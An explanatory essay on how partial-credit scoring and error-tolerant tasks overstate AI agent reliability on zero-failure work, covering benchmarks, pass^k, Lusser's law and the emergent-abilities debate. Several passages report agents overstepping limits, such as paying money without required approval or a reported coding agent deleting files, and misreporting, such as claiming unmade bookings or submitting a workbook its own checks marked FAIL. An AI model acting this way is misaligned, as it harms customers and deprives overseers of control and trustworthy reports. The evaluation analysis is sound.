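# Why AI success on error-tolerant tasks overstates success on zero-failure tasks

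## Tasks that forgive errors and tasks that do not

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling other software or sending messages. Unlike a plain chatbot, which only writes answers, an agent can change a file, a database or a bank balance. Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many leading developers have committed to using measurements of what a model can do when they decide which safeguards it needs.

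The kind of task a score comes from matters. On some tasks, an agent can notice a mistake and carry on, or hand over mostly correct work that is still useful. On others, a single mistake spoils the whole result.

### Agents, runs and steps

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word "trial" instead. Agents behave differently from run to run, so testers usually repeat each task. During a run, the agent acts, reads what happened and acts again until it says it is finished or reaches a limit. A grader (a program, another model or a person) then decides whether the run succeeded. A careful grader checks the final state of the environment as well as the agent's own account, because an agent may say it booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

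*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a typical current benchmark, with 300 tasks on 20 websites modelled on services such as Slack and Airbnb and a limit of 50 browser actions per task. Each task has a short list of criteria. One criterion might be that a file with a certain name exists and contains the new date of a meeting. A task counts as a success only if it meets every criterion.

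A step here means a required part of a task that the agent gets right or wrong. It is usually much bigger than one action. OpenAI's model GPT-6.1 Sol made about 33 tool calls per task on WebArena-Pro, while the hand-annotated tasks had between two and three criteria each. An agent can therefore click the wrong button, go back, and still meet every criterion.

Such a test produces two kinds of score. The full-completion rate is the share of runs in which every required step succeeds. Partial credit is the share of steps passed, even if the task fails.

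### Four properties that make a task forgiving

Partial results are often valuable, but not in every task. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a proposal for measuring the reliability of agents, points out that an agent which completes 8 of 10 subtasks is meaningfully better than one which completes 1 of 10, although both fail a pass-or-fail test. This is true when the subtasks are ten separate translations, but a bank account number with eight of its ten digits correct is no more useful than one with a single correct digit. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of 50 tasks at two simulated banks, includes a task in which the agent must divide $40,000 among three business partners. In fifteen runs the agent paid out exactly $40,000 but got every partner's share wrong, overpaying one by $165 and underpaying the others by $96.25 and $68.75.

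Tasks also differ in whether the agent can repair an error during the run. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) lists the ways to continue after a failure: retry the action, roll back to an earlier state, resume from a saved point, or make a new plan. The alternative is to stop or pass the problem to someone else. All of these responses require somebody to notice the error. A programmer's test suite reveals many errors within seconds, but there is no comparable check for a misjudged sentence in a contract.

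Tasks also differ in whether they can be attempted again from the start. Testers can nearly always restart a task because they control the environment. Kerboua and colleagues, for example, reset every website to its original state before each task. Outside the laboratory, the starting conditions may be gone, or the attempt may have used up something that can't be replaced. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a limited number of guesses.

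Finally, a task may contain an irreversible step, an action whose effects nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full. The actor must already have the power to restore it without another person's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Backups cannot meet the last condition. For example, a company can delete a public message, but its readers still know what it said. Compensation, such as a refund, is a weaker remedy than restoration because harm may have spread before the money comes back.

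*Revisable by Design* (2026) treats reversibility as a structural property of a task, fixed by the available tools and known before the run begins. It also draws a good distinction between an agent's beliefs, which a developer can always roll back by cutting the agent's context, and its changes to the world. Treating reversibility as fixed is a useful first approximation, but it fails easily. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that another writer had edited in the meantime, they erased the other writer's work along with the agent's change. Restoring the copy would have cleanly reversed the agent's action before the second edit, but not after it.

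Irreversibility should be listed separately because whether an action can be undone does not determine the answers to the other questions, such as how much harm an error does or whether a second attempt is possible. Sending an email with a small typo is irreversible but harmless. An exam with a strict deadline allows no second attempt, even though it involves no irreversible act.

A *tolerant task*, then, is one in which partial success has value, or in which the agent can repair errors or somebody can repeat the attempt. A *zero-failure task* fails as a whole if any required step fails, with no repair and no second attempt. Here is how four ordinary jobs compare:

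| Task | Do partial results have value? | Can the agent repair errors during the run? | Can anyone attempt it again? | Is any step irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report for a colleague | Yes, a good half saves work | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixing code against tests | Sometimes: three bugs fixed out of four may help | Yes, and the tests reveal many errors | Yes, from a saved copy | No, while the code stays out of live use |
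| Sending a customer a binding offer | No, a wrong price binds the company even if the rest is right | Only before sending | No, a new offer does not erase the old one | Yes, the sending |
| Transferring money | Rarely | Only before the payment goes out | Only if the money comes back | Often |

The lower two rows show a common pattern, in which most of the work tolerates errors until one step that does not. In one Bank-World task, the agent has to settle the sale of a truck and divide the remaining $10,105.91 between the customer's operating account and a credit line. The customer wants to keep some of the money for payroll but has not said how much. In one run, Grok 4.7, a model from xAI, asked for the amount, waited for the answer, and posted $6,000 to the operating account and the rest to the credit line. In another run, it posted the entire sum to the operating account, acknowledged that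 nobody had given an amount, and offered to change the split later. Offering to fix things later is reasonable in drafting, but this task required the customer's instruction before the money moved, so even a correct guess of $6,000 would have failed.

A task's length does not determine whether it forgives errors. One of the tasks that Kwa and colleagues used, which takes a skilled person about eight hours, is to speed up a program that simulates trades, with a thirtyfold improvement as the goal. The agent can keep timing new versions and discarding the bad ones. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged accident with a coding agent that lasted less than two minutes. Mistakes can still be harder to repair in longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including the chance of an irreversible mistake, the difficulty of resetting and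 the lack of any way to check an answer mid-run, and found that longer tasks tended to be messier. That correlation comes from a single collection of tasks, mostly in software.

Irreversible actions are a small part of what agents do at present. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic's own model classified the calls, and the sample consists of single calls, so the figure doesn't measure how many whole tasks contain an irreversible action. An agent that edits files for an hour and then emails a client makes perhaps a hundred reversible calls and one irreversible call, so only about 1% of its calls are irreversible even though the task includes an action that can't be undone.

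### The claim, stated exactly

The idea that success on tolerant tasks overstates success on zero-failure tasks contains a piece of arithmetic and two questions of fact.

The arithmetic concerns one agent and one set of steps. Suppose a task has $n$ required steps and the agent passes $k$ of them in some run. Partial credit for the run is $k/n$. The full-completion score is 1 if $k=n$ and 0 otherwise, so it can never be higher than $k/n$. The same holds after averaging over any number of runs. Write $S$ for the average share of steps passed and $F$ for the full-completion rate:

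$$F \le S, \qquad S - F = (1-F)\,m,$$

where $m$ is the average share of steps passed in the runs that failed. The two scores are equal only if every failed run passes nothing at all, or if no run fails. No experiment could overturn this.

The share of steps an agent passes only loosely limits the share of runs it completes without error. An agent that passes 90% of steps on ten-step tasks might complete nine runs in ten perfectly and fail every step of the tenth, which gives a full-completion rate of 90%. Or it might miss exactly one step in every run, which gives a rate of zero. If errors are independent, the steps' success probabilities multiply, and the rate falls in between. Only a very high step pass rate narrows the range much. The full-completion rate $F$ is at least $1-n(1-S)$, where $n$ is the number of steps and $S$ is the share passed, so an agent that passes 99% of steps on ten-step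 tasks must complete at least 90% of its runs.

The gap between the average share of criteria passed and the share of tasks completed in full varies in practice. On WebArena-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 62.3% of tasks in full and passed 75.0% of criteria on average, so its failed runs must have passed about a third of their criteria. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of tests built around scientific work, found that failed tasks still passed between 52% and 66% of their checks, with gaps of 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points depending on the agent.

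Part of that variation comes from the choice of how to group steps and score partial success. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that gather and organise knowledge, defines four scores for the same run by grouping steps into checkpoints. If a run has one checkpoint of eight steps, all correct, and another of two steps, one of them correct, the share of correct steps is 90%. Averaging the fraction within each checkpoint gives 75%, counting only finished checkpoints gives 50%, and full completion gives zero.

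Results from Bank-World give reason to doubt that a tolerant score predicts the strict one, or even ranks agents in the same order. On its single-turn tasks, where the agent gets one assignment and no further messages from the user, Google's Gemini 4 Argon earned an average reward of 0.513 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned 0.438. Yet Opus completed more runs in full, 42.0% against 38.5%. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so these results don't establish that Opus is better at banking tasks. Still, the reversal shows that a lead in partial credit need not carry over to full completion.

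Success on error-tolerant tasks is certain to overstate success on zero-failure tasks only when both involve the same steps. Across different tasks, this is at most a tendency, and each case needs its own evidence. WebArena-Pro, for example, has a separate development set of easier tasks. A simple agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fully completed 75.0% of those tasks but earned only 35.5% in partial credit on the main test set. Its strict score on the easier tasks was therefore more than double its lenient score on the harder ones.

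### Three ways a score can mislead

Partial credit is the easiest source of overstatement to spot, because the scoring rule usually appears beside the result. Readers can look for the full-completion rate and use that instead.

Counting the best of several runs is a less obvious way to forgive errors. Testers report both pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do, and the two can rank agents in opposite orders. On the 25 Bank-World tasks in which a simulated employee answers questions and changes instructions, Grok 4.7 succeeded at least once in eight runs on 22 tasks but never succeeded in all eight runs on any task. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at least once on only 14 tasks but succeeded in all eight runs on five of them. Someone who can inspect eight drafts and keep one might prefer Grok, but a bank that sends each payment once has no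 other attempts to choose from.

Overstatement is hardest to spot when tasks let an agent repair its errors, because the scoring itself may be strict. WebArena-Pro's 62.3% counts only runs that pass every criterion, but it includes runs in which the agent opened the wrong page, or filled in a wrong value and corrected it before the end. The final grade does not reflect those errors. The rate may fall if the agent cannot correct them, but this cannot be established by arithmetic alone, because an agent might proceed more carefully when it cannot undo a mistake. Kwa and colleagues' tasks have a similar limitation. The tasks averaged 3.2 of 16 on messiness and none scored above 8. The researchers also say that work demanding very high reliability is under-represented because it is difficult to measure.

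Average scores also combine minor and serious mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that a success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting slip from a deleted file. A zero-failure task requires the agent to get the particular unforgiving step right, which general competence does not reliably predict. Rupawalla checked nine Bank-World tasks in which the agent needed approval before moving money. Among runs that made the payment, Gemini paid without approval or above the approved amount in 17 of 64, Opus paid without approval in 11 of 61, and Sol paid without approval or in the wrong amount in 13 of 63. Grok did not break the approval rule in any of its 67, although it did not succeed on all eight runs of any of the 25 interactive tasks.

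## How partial credit changes a score

Suppose a company asks an agent to prepare and file its tax return, and a grader applies ten checks. Checks 1 to 4 concern the figures the agent collects, checks 5 to 8 the calculations, and checks 9 and 10 the filing. The grader also treats these three groups as milestones worth 20, 30 and 50 points, and awards a milestone's points only if all of its checks pass. Two agents make five runs each, with these invented results:

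| Run | Agent A: checks passed | Agent A: milestone points | Agent B: checks passed | Agent B: milestone points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 (missed check 10) | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 9 (missed check 10) | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 9 (missed check 10) | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 9 (missed check 4) | 80 | 4 (checks 1 to 4) | 20 |
| 5 | 9 (missed check 7) | 70 | 2 (checks 1 and 2) | 0 |
| **Average share of checks** | **90%** | | **72%** | |
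| **Full-completion rate** | **0%** | | **60%** | |
| **Average milestone points** | | **60** | | **64** |

Agent A leads agent B by 18 percentage points on checks passed but trails by 60 on full completion. It also trails by 4 points on milestones, but that result depends on the weights. If the three milestones were worth 40, 40 and 20 points instead, agent A would score 72 and agent B 68 for the same runs.

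An accountant who reviews every return might prefer agent A if the single error is easy to find. If the returns go straight to the tax office, agent B is better, though few companies would accept a 60% success rate there.

Some benchmarks weight individual checks instead of milestones. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, reports the full-completion rate next to a weighted average,

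$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on check $i$, between 0 and 1, and $w_i$ is the weight of that check. The weighted average is there to separate near misses from early breakdowns. Under strict scoring, agent A's first run and agent B's fifth both get zero, even though one went wrong at the last check and the other stopped after two figures.

### Rescoring real runs

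*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collects results from 30 agent benchmarks and rescores the three that kept several check results per task. It changes only the rule for combining those checks into a score.

| Benchmark | Checks per task (average) | Runs passing all checks | Average share of checks passed | Runs passing at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 1.5 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |
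| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 3.1 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 60 | 0.17% | 29.3% | 30.3% |

The gap between partial credit and full completion is widest on the legal benchmark, where a typical task has about 60 checks and missing one reduces the strict score to zero. The benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of checks can't fully explain the gap. Only some of the legal failures were near misses, with 8.2% of all runs failing despite passing at least 80% of their checks.

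Partial credit distorts agents' scores much more than their ranking. On a scale where 1 means that two scoring rules rank the agents identically, Krsteski and colleagues found correlations of 0.975 on HarveyAI-Lab, 1.000 on τ²-bench and 0.986 on TheAgentCompany. Only five agents ran HarveyAI-Lab, so a single tie is enough to produce 0.975 without any reversal. Rank swaps like the one between agents A and B are possible but look uncommon, at least in these small samples.

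Partial credit also tends to raise weaker agents' scores more. *Act As a Real Researcher* found the largest gaps between scores with and without partial credit among its weaker models, which more often solved part of a task before failing it. This is partly because an agent that fails more often has more failed runs in which to earn partial credit.

### What counts as finishing a part

A partial score also depends on how well a part must be done to count. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned five machine-learning papers into research tasks. The agent received each paper's datasets, evaluation code and baselines (the existing methods the paper set out to beat), but not the paper's own method. It had to come up with a method, run the experiments and try to beat the baselines. The five tasks contained 39 sub-tasks, usually different datasets or settings for the same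 method, with one primary sub-task per task.

An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, and it beat the strongest provided baseline on the primary sub-task in 1 of 15 runs (6.7%).

These figures measure different things, so they can't be read as partial credit and full success on the same scale. A sub-task counted as complete if the agent produced a valid result, however poor, while beating the baseline required a good result on the primary sub-task only. The agent produced a valid result on that sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs, so its failures to beat the baseline were mostly due to weak results rather than missing ones. In a more extreme example from a separate test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex completed every sub-task of a project on explaining predictions about time series, but its primary score was only 17% of the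 withheld method's.

A score that looks close to the best known result can mislead too. On a task about teaching a model new categories without losing old ones, the GPT-5 agent's best run reached about 94% of the withheld method's score. The baseline in the agent's starting files reached about 99%, so the agent would have scored higher by submitting that baseline.

The one successful run scored 0.589 on the main measure for the time-series task, beating both the baseline and the researchers' published solution, which was withheld and scored 0.463. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the success rate would probably be higher today.

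### Strict scores on an incomplete list of checks

Requiring every check to pass does not help if the checks leave out part of the job. *Research Update* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, compares automatic and human judgments of the same code. METR took 18 real requests for changes to two large open-source projects. Human developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to make each change, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each change without seeing the original developers' tests. The automatic scoring counted an attempt as successful only if the code passed every test.

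METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, at most one per task, and asked whether the project could merge (accept) the code without substantial extra work. They looked for five kinds of fault, any one of which was enough to fail a submission: broken core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other code quality problems.

The agent passed the automatic tests in 38% (± 19 percentage points) of its runs, but none of the 15 reviewed submissions was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed every automatic test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Of these four, three had poor documentation, three had formatting errors, two had other quality problems, and one had a fault in its core functionality.

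Both scores were all-or-nothing, but they differed because the automatic tests covered about one of the five things the reviewers looked for. A perfect test result therefore amounted to partial credit when judged by what the projects needed.

A developer can still repair the code before merging it, so this is not zero-failure work. METR estimated that the submissions that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original changes took. The estimate for all 15 submissions was 42 minutes. Code that scores zero on the strict review can still save someone time. The estimates are rough, the sample is small, and both projects have unusually high standards.

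A larger study by METR (2026) supports the main finding. Four maintainers, who decide what enters a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Nearly all of the changes had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers approved only 68% of a comparison set of human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all attempts, the approval rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic pass rate.

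METR also tried a more lenient rule, under which a change succeeded if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Before adjustment, this narrowed the gap from 35 points to 24. But the lenient rule also raised the success rate of human-written changes, and after adjustment the gap was about the same as under the stricter rule. METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the agents can do, because they had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

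### The debate over sudden abilities

The choice between partial and strict scoring was also central to an earlier debate about whether AI abilities appear suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They said nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models.

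Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many reported jumps in model ability came from the scoring rule. Their main example is arithmetic. Suppose an answer has five digits and the model has the same chance $p$ of getting each digit right. The expected number of wrong digits is $5(1-p)$, while the chance of a completely correct answer is $p^5$ if the errors are independent.

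| Chance of getting each digit right | Expected number of wrong digits | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row has half a wrong digit fewer than the one before. The strict score rises 5 points at the first step and 26 at the last, so a steady improvement looks like a late jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. When the researchers instead counted the edits needed to correct the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed incapable got some answers exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the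 claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave credit only when the model's top choice on a multiple-choice question was correct. The researchers note that large models may still have emergent abilities.

Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict metric is often the one people care about, since someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei considers any partial credit for it arbitrary. Wei also shows tasks on which performance jumps at the same model size even under metrics that give partial credit. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised another objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that the abilities remain unpredictable unless someone can explain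 which metrics will show a jump, and when.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jump nears one metre. Both measurements are correct. Many reasoning tasks have a similar threshold because one wrong step can invalidate everything after it.

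Later experiments suggest that scoring explains only some of the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that models gave to the correct answer on two exam-style benchmarks. Even this continuous measure began to improve only after the model's prediction error in training had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that learned addition from different random starting points, and scored each by its largest error on any single token (a small unit of text, such as a digit). The scores still fell into separate clusters. This metric has no cut-off, but a single bad token can determine the score, so the result doesn't show that the clusters would remain if errors were averaged across tokens. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that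 continuous metrics smooth out some jumps and leave others.

This is a reason for forecasters to collect partial scores. A developer who records only full completion may see 0% for several generations of models and then be surprised when one succeeds. Counting completed steps can show progress much earlier, which is one reason testers do it in simulated cyberattacks. But forecasting full completion also requires a rule for converting partial scores into completion rates. In the arithmetic example that rule is $p^5$, and it holds only because the errors are independent and every digit is equally hard. No such rule would work for agents A and B, since the agent with the higher average never finishes the task. Wei wrote that there was no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict exact-match performance. Windows on Theory adds that people may not know how to divide a task into parts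 until someone has solved it.

The jump is real for someone who needs the whole task done, because a bank account number with one wrong digit is as useless as one with two.

### When partial credit is the right measure

Partial credit suits tasks whose parts each have value on their own, such as ten separate translations. It also helps show where an agent fails on any task, and it helps compare strong agents. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that pass-or-fail scoring discards too much information for such comparisons. One of the benchmarks they rescored, ALE-Bench, contains 40 programming contests. The contest scores separate its ten best models into three statistically distinct groups. When the researchers counted only whether a model matched the median human contestant, all ten tied, although nearly half of all runs had beaten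 that human.

Only credit for exceeding the human's level broke the tie; partial credit up to that level did not. Dong and colleagues found a similar difference when they repeated a task about speeding up a financial calculation. Every run by three models passed, but one model's typical solution was 10.9 times faster than the starting program, while the other two models' were 1.3 times faster.

This kind of graded score measures how well an agent did a job, not how many required parts it finished. It suits only tasks that measure a quantity such as speed, which make up 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Under the proposed score, any run that fails a basic validity check gets zero, so a very fast program that computes the wrong thing gets no credit.

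### Checks of unequal importance

Weights can make a payment check count for more than a file name check, but no set of weights can account for a check whose failure makes the rest of the work worthless. If that check carries half the total weight, a run that fails only that check still scores 50%.

Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *sudo L7* by deciding in advance which criteria are essential. Their 60 software tasks have 1,287 criteria, of which 374 are essential. An attempt passes only if it fully meets every essential criterion for its task, and the other 913 criteria can never make it fail. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, passed 52.2% of its attempts.

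More than half of the essential criteria concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent told the truth about what it had tested. Heiner and colleagues defend this by comparison with a coworker's report, in which one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt everything else. They also describe a password manager that nobody should release, even though it works and has every requested feature, because it displays the saved passwords in plain text.

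A strict rule magnifies grading mistakes, because one wrong verdict on an essential criterion can change the result of the whole attempt, while the same error would move a partial score only slightly. When Heiner and colleagues tested three candidate AI graders, each agreed with a human engineer on 85% to 86% of verdicts, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. Each task has roughly six essential criteria, so even a careful grader will get the result of some attempts wrong.

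Another approach is to keep the average but cap it after a serious failure. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, do this for financial models that agents build as spreadsheets. One agent's workbook for a telecommunications company passed 24 of 25 scored items, or 96%. It failed the balance sheet item, which requires total assets to equal liabilities plus equity. The two sides differed by more than 21% of total assets in each of the five forecast years. The workbook had a page of automatic checks that displayed "FAIL" for each of those years, but the agent submitted it anyway. Adding the item scores gives this workbook 60 points out of 100. The cap lowers that to 40, which is still generous for a model that the researchers consider unusable.

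Scores also depend on how graders treat unfinished work. The model Doubao 2.1-pro produced a valid workbook for only 12 of 48 companies. Lu and colleagues found that it ranked 8th of 24 models when they averaged only the finished workbooks, and 22nd when they counted the missing ones as zero.

Removing the caps had a smaller effect on the ranking, reversing the order of 11 of the 276 pairs of models. In 10 of those reversals, the model that moved ahead was the one that more often produced workbooks with a serious structural failure.

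## How small errors multiply over many steps

Many zero-failure tasks are chains in which the first error ends the run. An agent completes such a task only if it gets the first step right, then the second, and so on to the last. Write $p_i$ for its step accuracy at step $i$, the probability that it gets this step right given that all the earlier ones were right. The full-completion rate is then

$$F = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n.$$

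This product is exact even if some steps are harder than others, because each factor already takes the earlier successes into account. If the steps are independent and equally hard, every factor is the same number $p$, and the product becomes

$$F = p^n.$$

Here $p$ and $n$ must refer to the same kind of step. On WebArena-Pro, for example, it would be a mistake to raise the accuracy of a single tool call to the power of the number of criteria.

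Engineers knew this rule decades before AI agents existed. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the German V-1 missile of the Second World War. According to post-war reports, the first ten V-1s all exploded on the launch pad or came down too early, although their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The builders brought in the mathematician Robert Lusser as a consultant. He worked out that if a system needs every component to work, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities. Two components that work 95% and 80% of the time make a system that works 76% of the time, which is worse than the weaker component alone. This rule, now known as Lusser's law, assumes that components fail independently. American engineers later responded to the problem by demanding better materials and designs for each part, and reliability improved.

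### A chain of 32 steps

Suppose a task has 32 steps and stops at the first error. Partial credit is the share of steps the agent finished before that point. A run gets through step $k$ with probability $p^k$, so the average share of steps finished is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^n)}{n\,(1-p)}.$$

| Step accuracy | Full-completion rate | Average share of steps finished |
|---|---|---|
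| 90% | 3% | 27% |
| 95% | 19% | 48% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 98% |

An agent with 95% step accuracy gets through almost half of the chain on average but finishes it in only one run out of five. The gap between average progress and completion rate is widest around this level of accuracy, at 29 percentage points. It is narrower for much weaker agents, which usually fail within the first few steps, and for much stronger ones, which nearly always finish.

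The gap is larger if the agent carries on after a mistake and can still earn credit for later steps. The average share of correct steps is then $p$. At 90% step accuracy, the agent would earn 90% partial credit on average but still complete the full task only 3% of the time.

### How long a chain an agent can complete

The same formula can be turned round to find the longest chain that an agent completes at some target rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon in steps:

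$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Step accuracy | Horizon at a 50% target | Horizon at an 80% target | Horizon at a 99% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

When errors are rare, the log of step accuracy, $\ln p$, is very close to minus the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete chains about ten times as long at the same target success rate. Raising that target from 50% to 99% divides the length of chain an agent can complete by 69. An agent with 99% step accuracy can finish a 69-step chain half of the time, but it reaches 99% success only on a single step. To finish all 69 steps 99% of the time, it would have to make no more than about one error in 6,900 steps.

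These horizons are measured in steps, while the time horizon that Kwa and colleagues use is based on how long tasks take a skilled person. Converting one into the other requires further assumptions.

### Small gains per step

On a chart of short-test scores, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks like a model that has stopped getting better. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this impression is misleading, since the same improvement makes the 50% horizon ten times longer. They assume that step accuracy is constant and that the agent never corrects itself, and then ask what step accuracy it would need for its 50% horizon to keep doubling. Starting from a horizon of one step, the answer after $t$ doublings is

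$$p = 2^{-1/2^t}.$$

Doubling the horizon from one step to two requires raising accuracy per step from 50% to 71%, while doubling it from 64 steps to 128 requires raising accuracy only from 98.9% to 99.5%. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in accuracy per step shrink. Sinha and colleagues think task length may be the better guide to economic value, because employers often pay people for their time.

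One of their experiments shows how small the differences per step can be. Models had to look up a series of numbers in a table and add them, all in a single reply. Among models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% of its answers correct, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If step accuracy were constant, the horizon formula would give 99.990% for GPT-5 and 99.948% for Claude, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points per step could explain a fivefold difference in length. Both models would probably have scored 100% on a test of a few hundred single steps. Reasoning models may correct some of their own mistakes before answering, so these figures estimate accuracy after any such corrections.

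Going from 99% to 99.9% is arguably not a small gain, because it means eliminating nine of every ten errors, and the errors that remain may be the hardest to remove. The formula can be used to calculate how much this would improve success over many steps, but not to predict how quickly developers will achieve it.

The formula explains how a large gap between step accuracy and full completion can close quickly. On a 693-step task, an agent with 99% step accuracy succeeds about once in a thousand runs, while one with 99.9% succeeds in half of them. The arithmetic example of Schaeffer and colleagues shows the same late jump on a shorter chain. But even as step accuracy improves, the horizon for 99% task success stays 69 times shorter than the horizon for 50%, a lag of about six doublings.

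### The argument that word-by-word models are doomed

According to The American Spectator's *Lusser's Law*, Lusser always suspected that engineers could not make rocket propulsion reliable enough. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Meta, came to a similar conclusion about language models.

These models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time and choose each token in the light of the ones before it. In the slides for a lecture to Harvard's mathematics department, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, pictures all possible texts as a branching tree in which the correct answers form a smaller tree. Let $e$ be the probability that any given token takes the model out of the smaller tree. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

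$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

This is Lusser's law with tokens as the components. LeCun's slide concludes that autoregressive models "are doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Another slide lists mathematics among the things they are not good for. (An earlier one in the same lecture shows off Meta's image generator with a request for a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with a robot's help.)

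Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a fully correct answer falls to a half after about 70 tokens if the per-token error rate $e$ is 1%. If $e$ is 0.1%, it falls to a half after about 700 tokens, or roughly a page of writing.

The argument's weakest premise is that errors are independent. LeCun calls this "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from the same month as the lecture, but he still describes the drift as exponential. Fridman asks whether the training data, which presumably contain more truth than falsehood, might counteract the drift. LeCun says no, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. He says developers might prepare a model for 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions are too varied to cover.

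The argument still has supporters. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation as early errors that the model cannot undo. It proposes a training method that lets a model erase parts of its reasoning.

### Are the errors equal, independent and permanent?

Miranda accepts the algebra and names three assumptions behind it: every token has the same error probability, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired.

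The first assumption is the main target of Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that only a few "key" tokens carry real risk, such as factual claims and logical connectives. The other tokens follow from grammar and from what the text has already established. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are key, the probability of a correct text is roughly

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

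where $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates on key tokens and on the rest, and $e_{\text{non}}$ approaches zero as the context grows.

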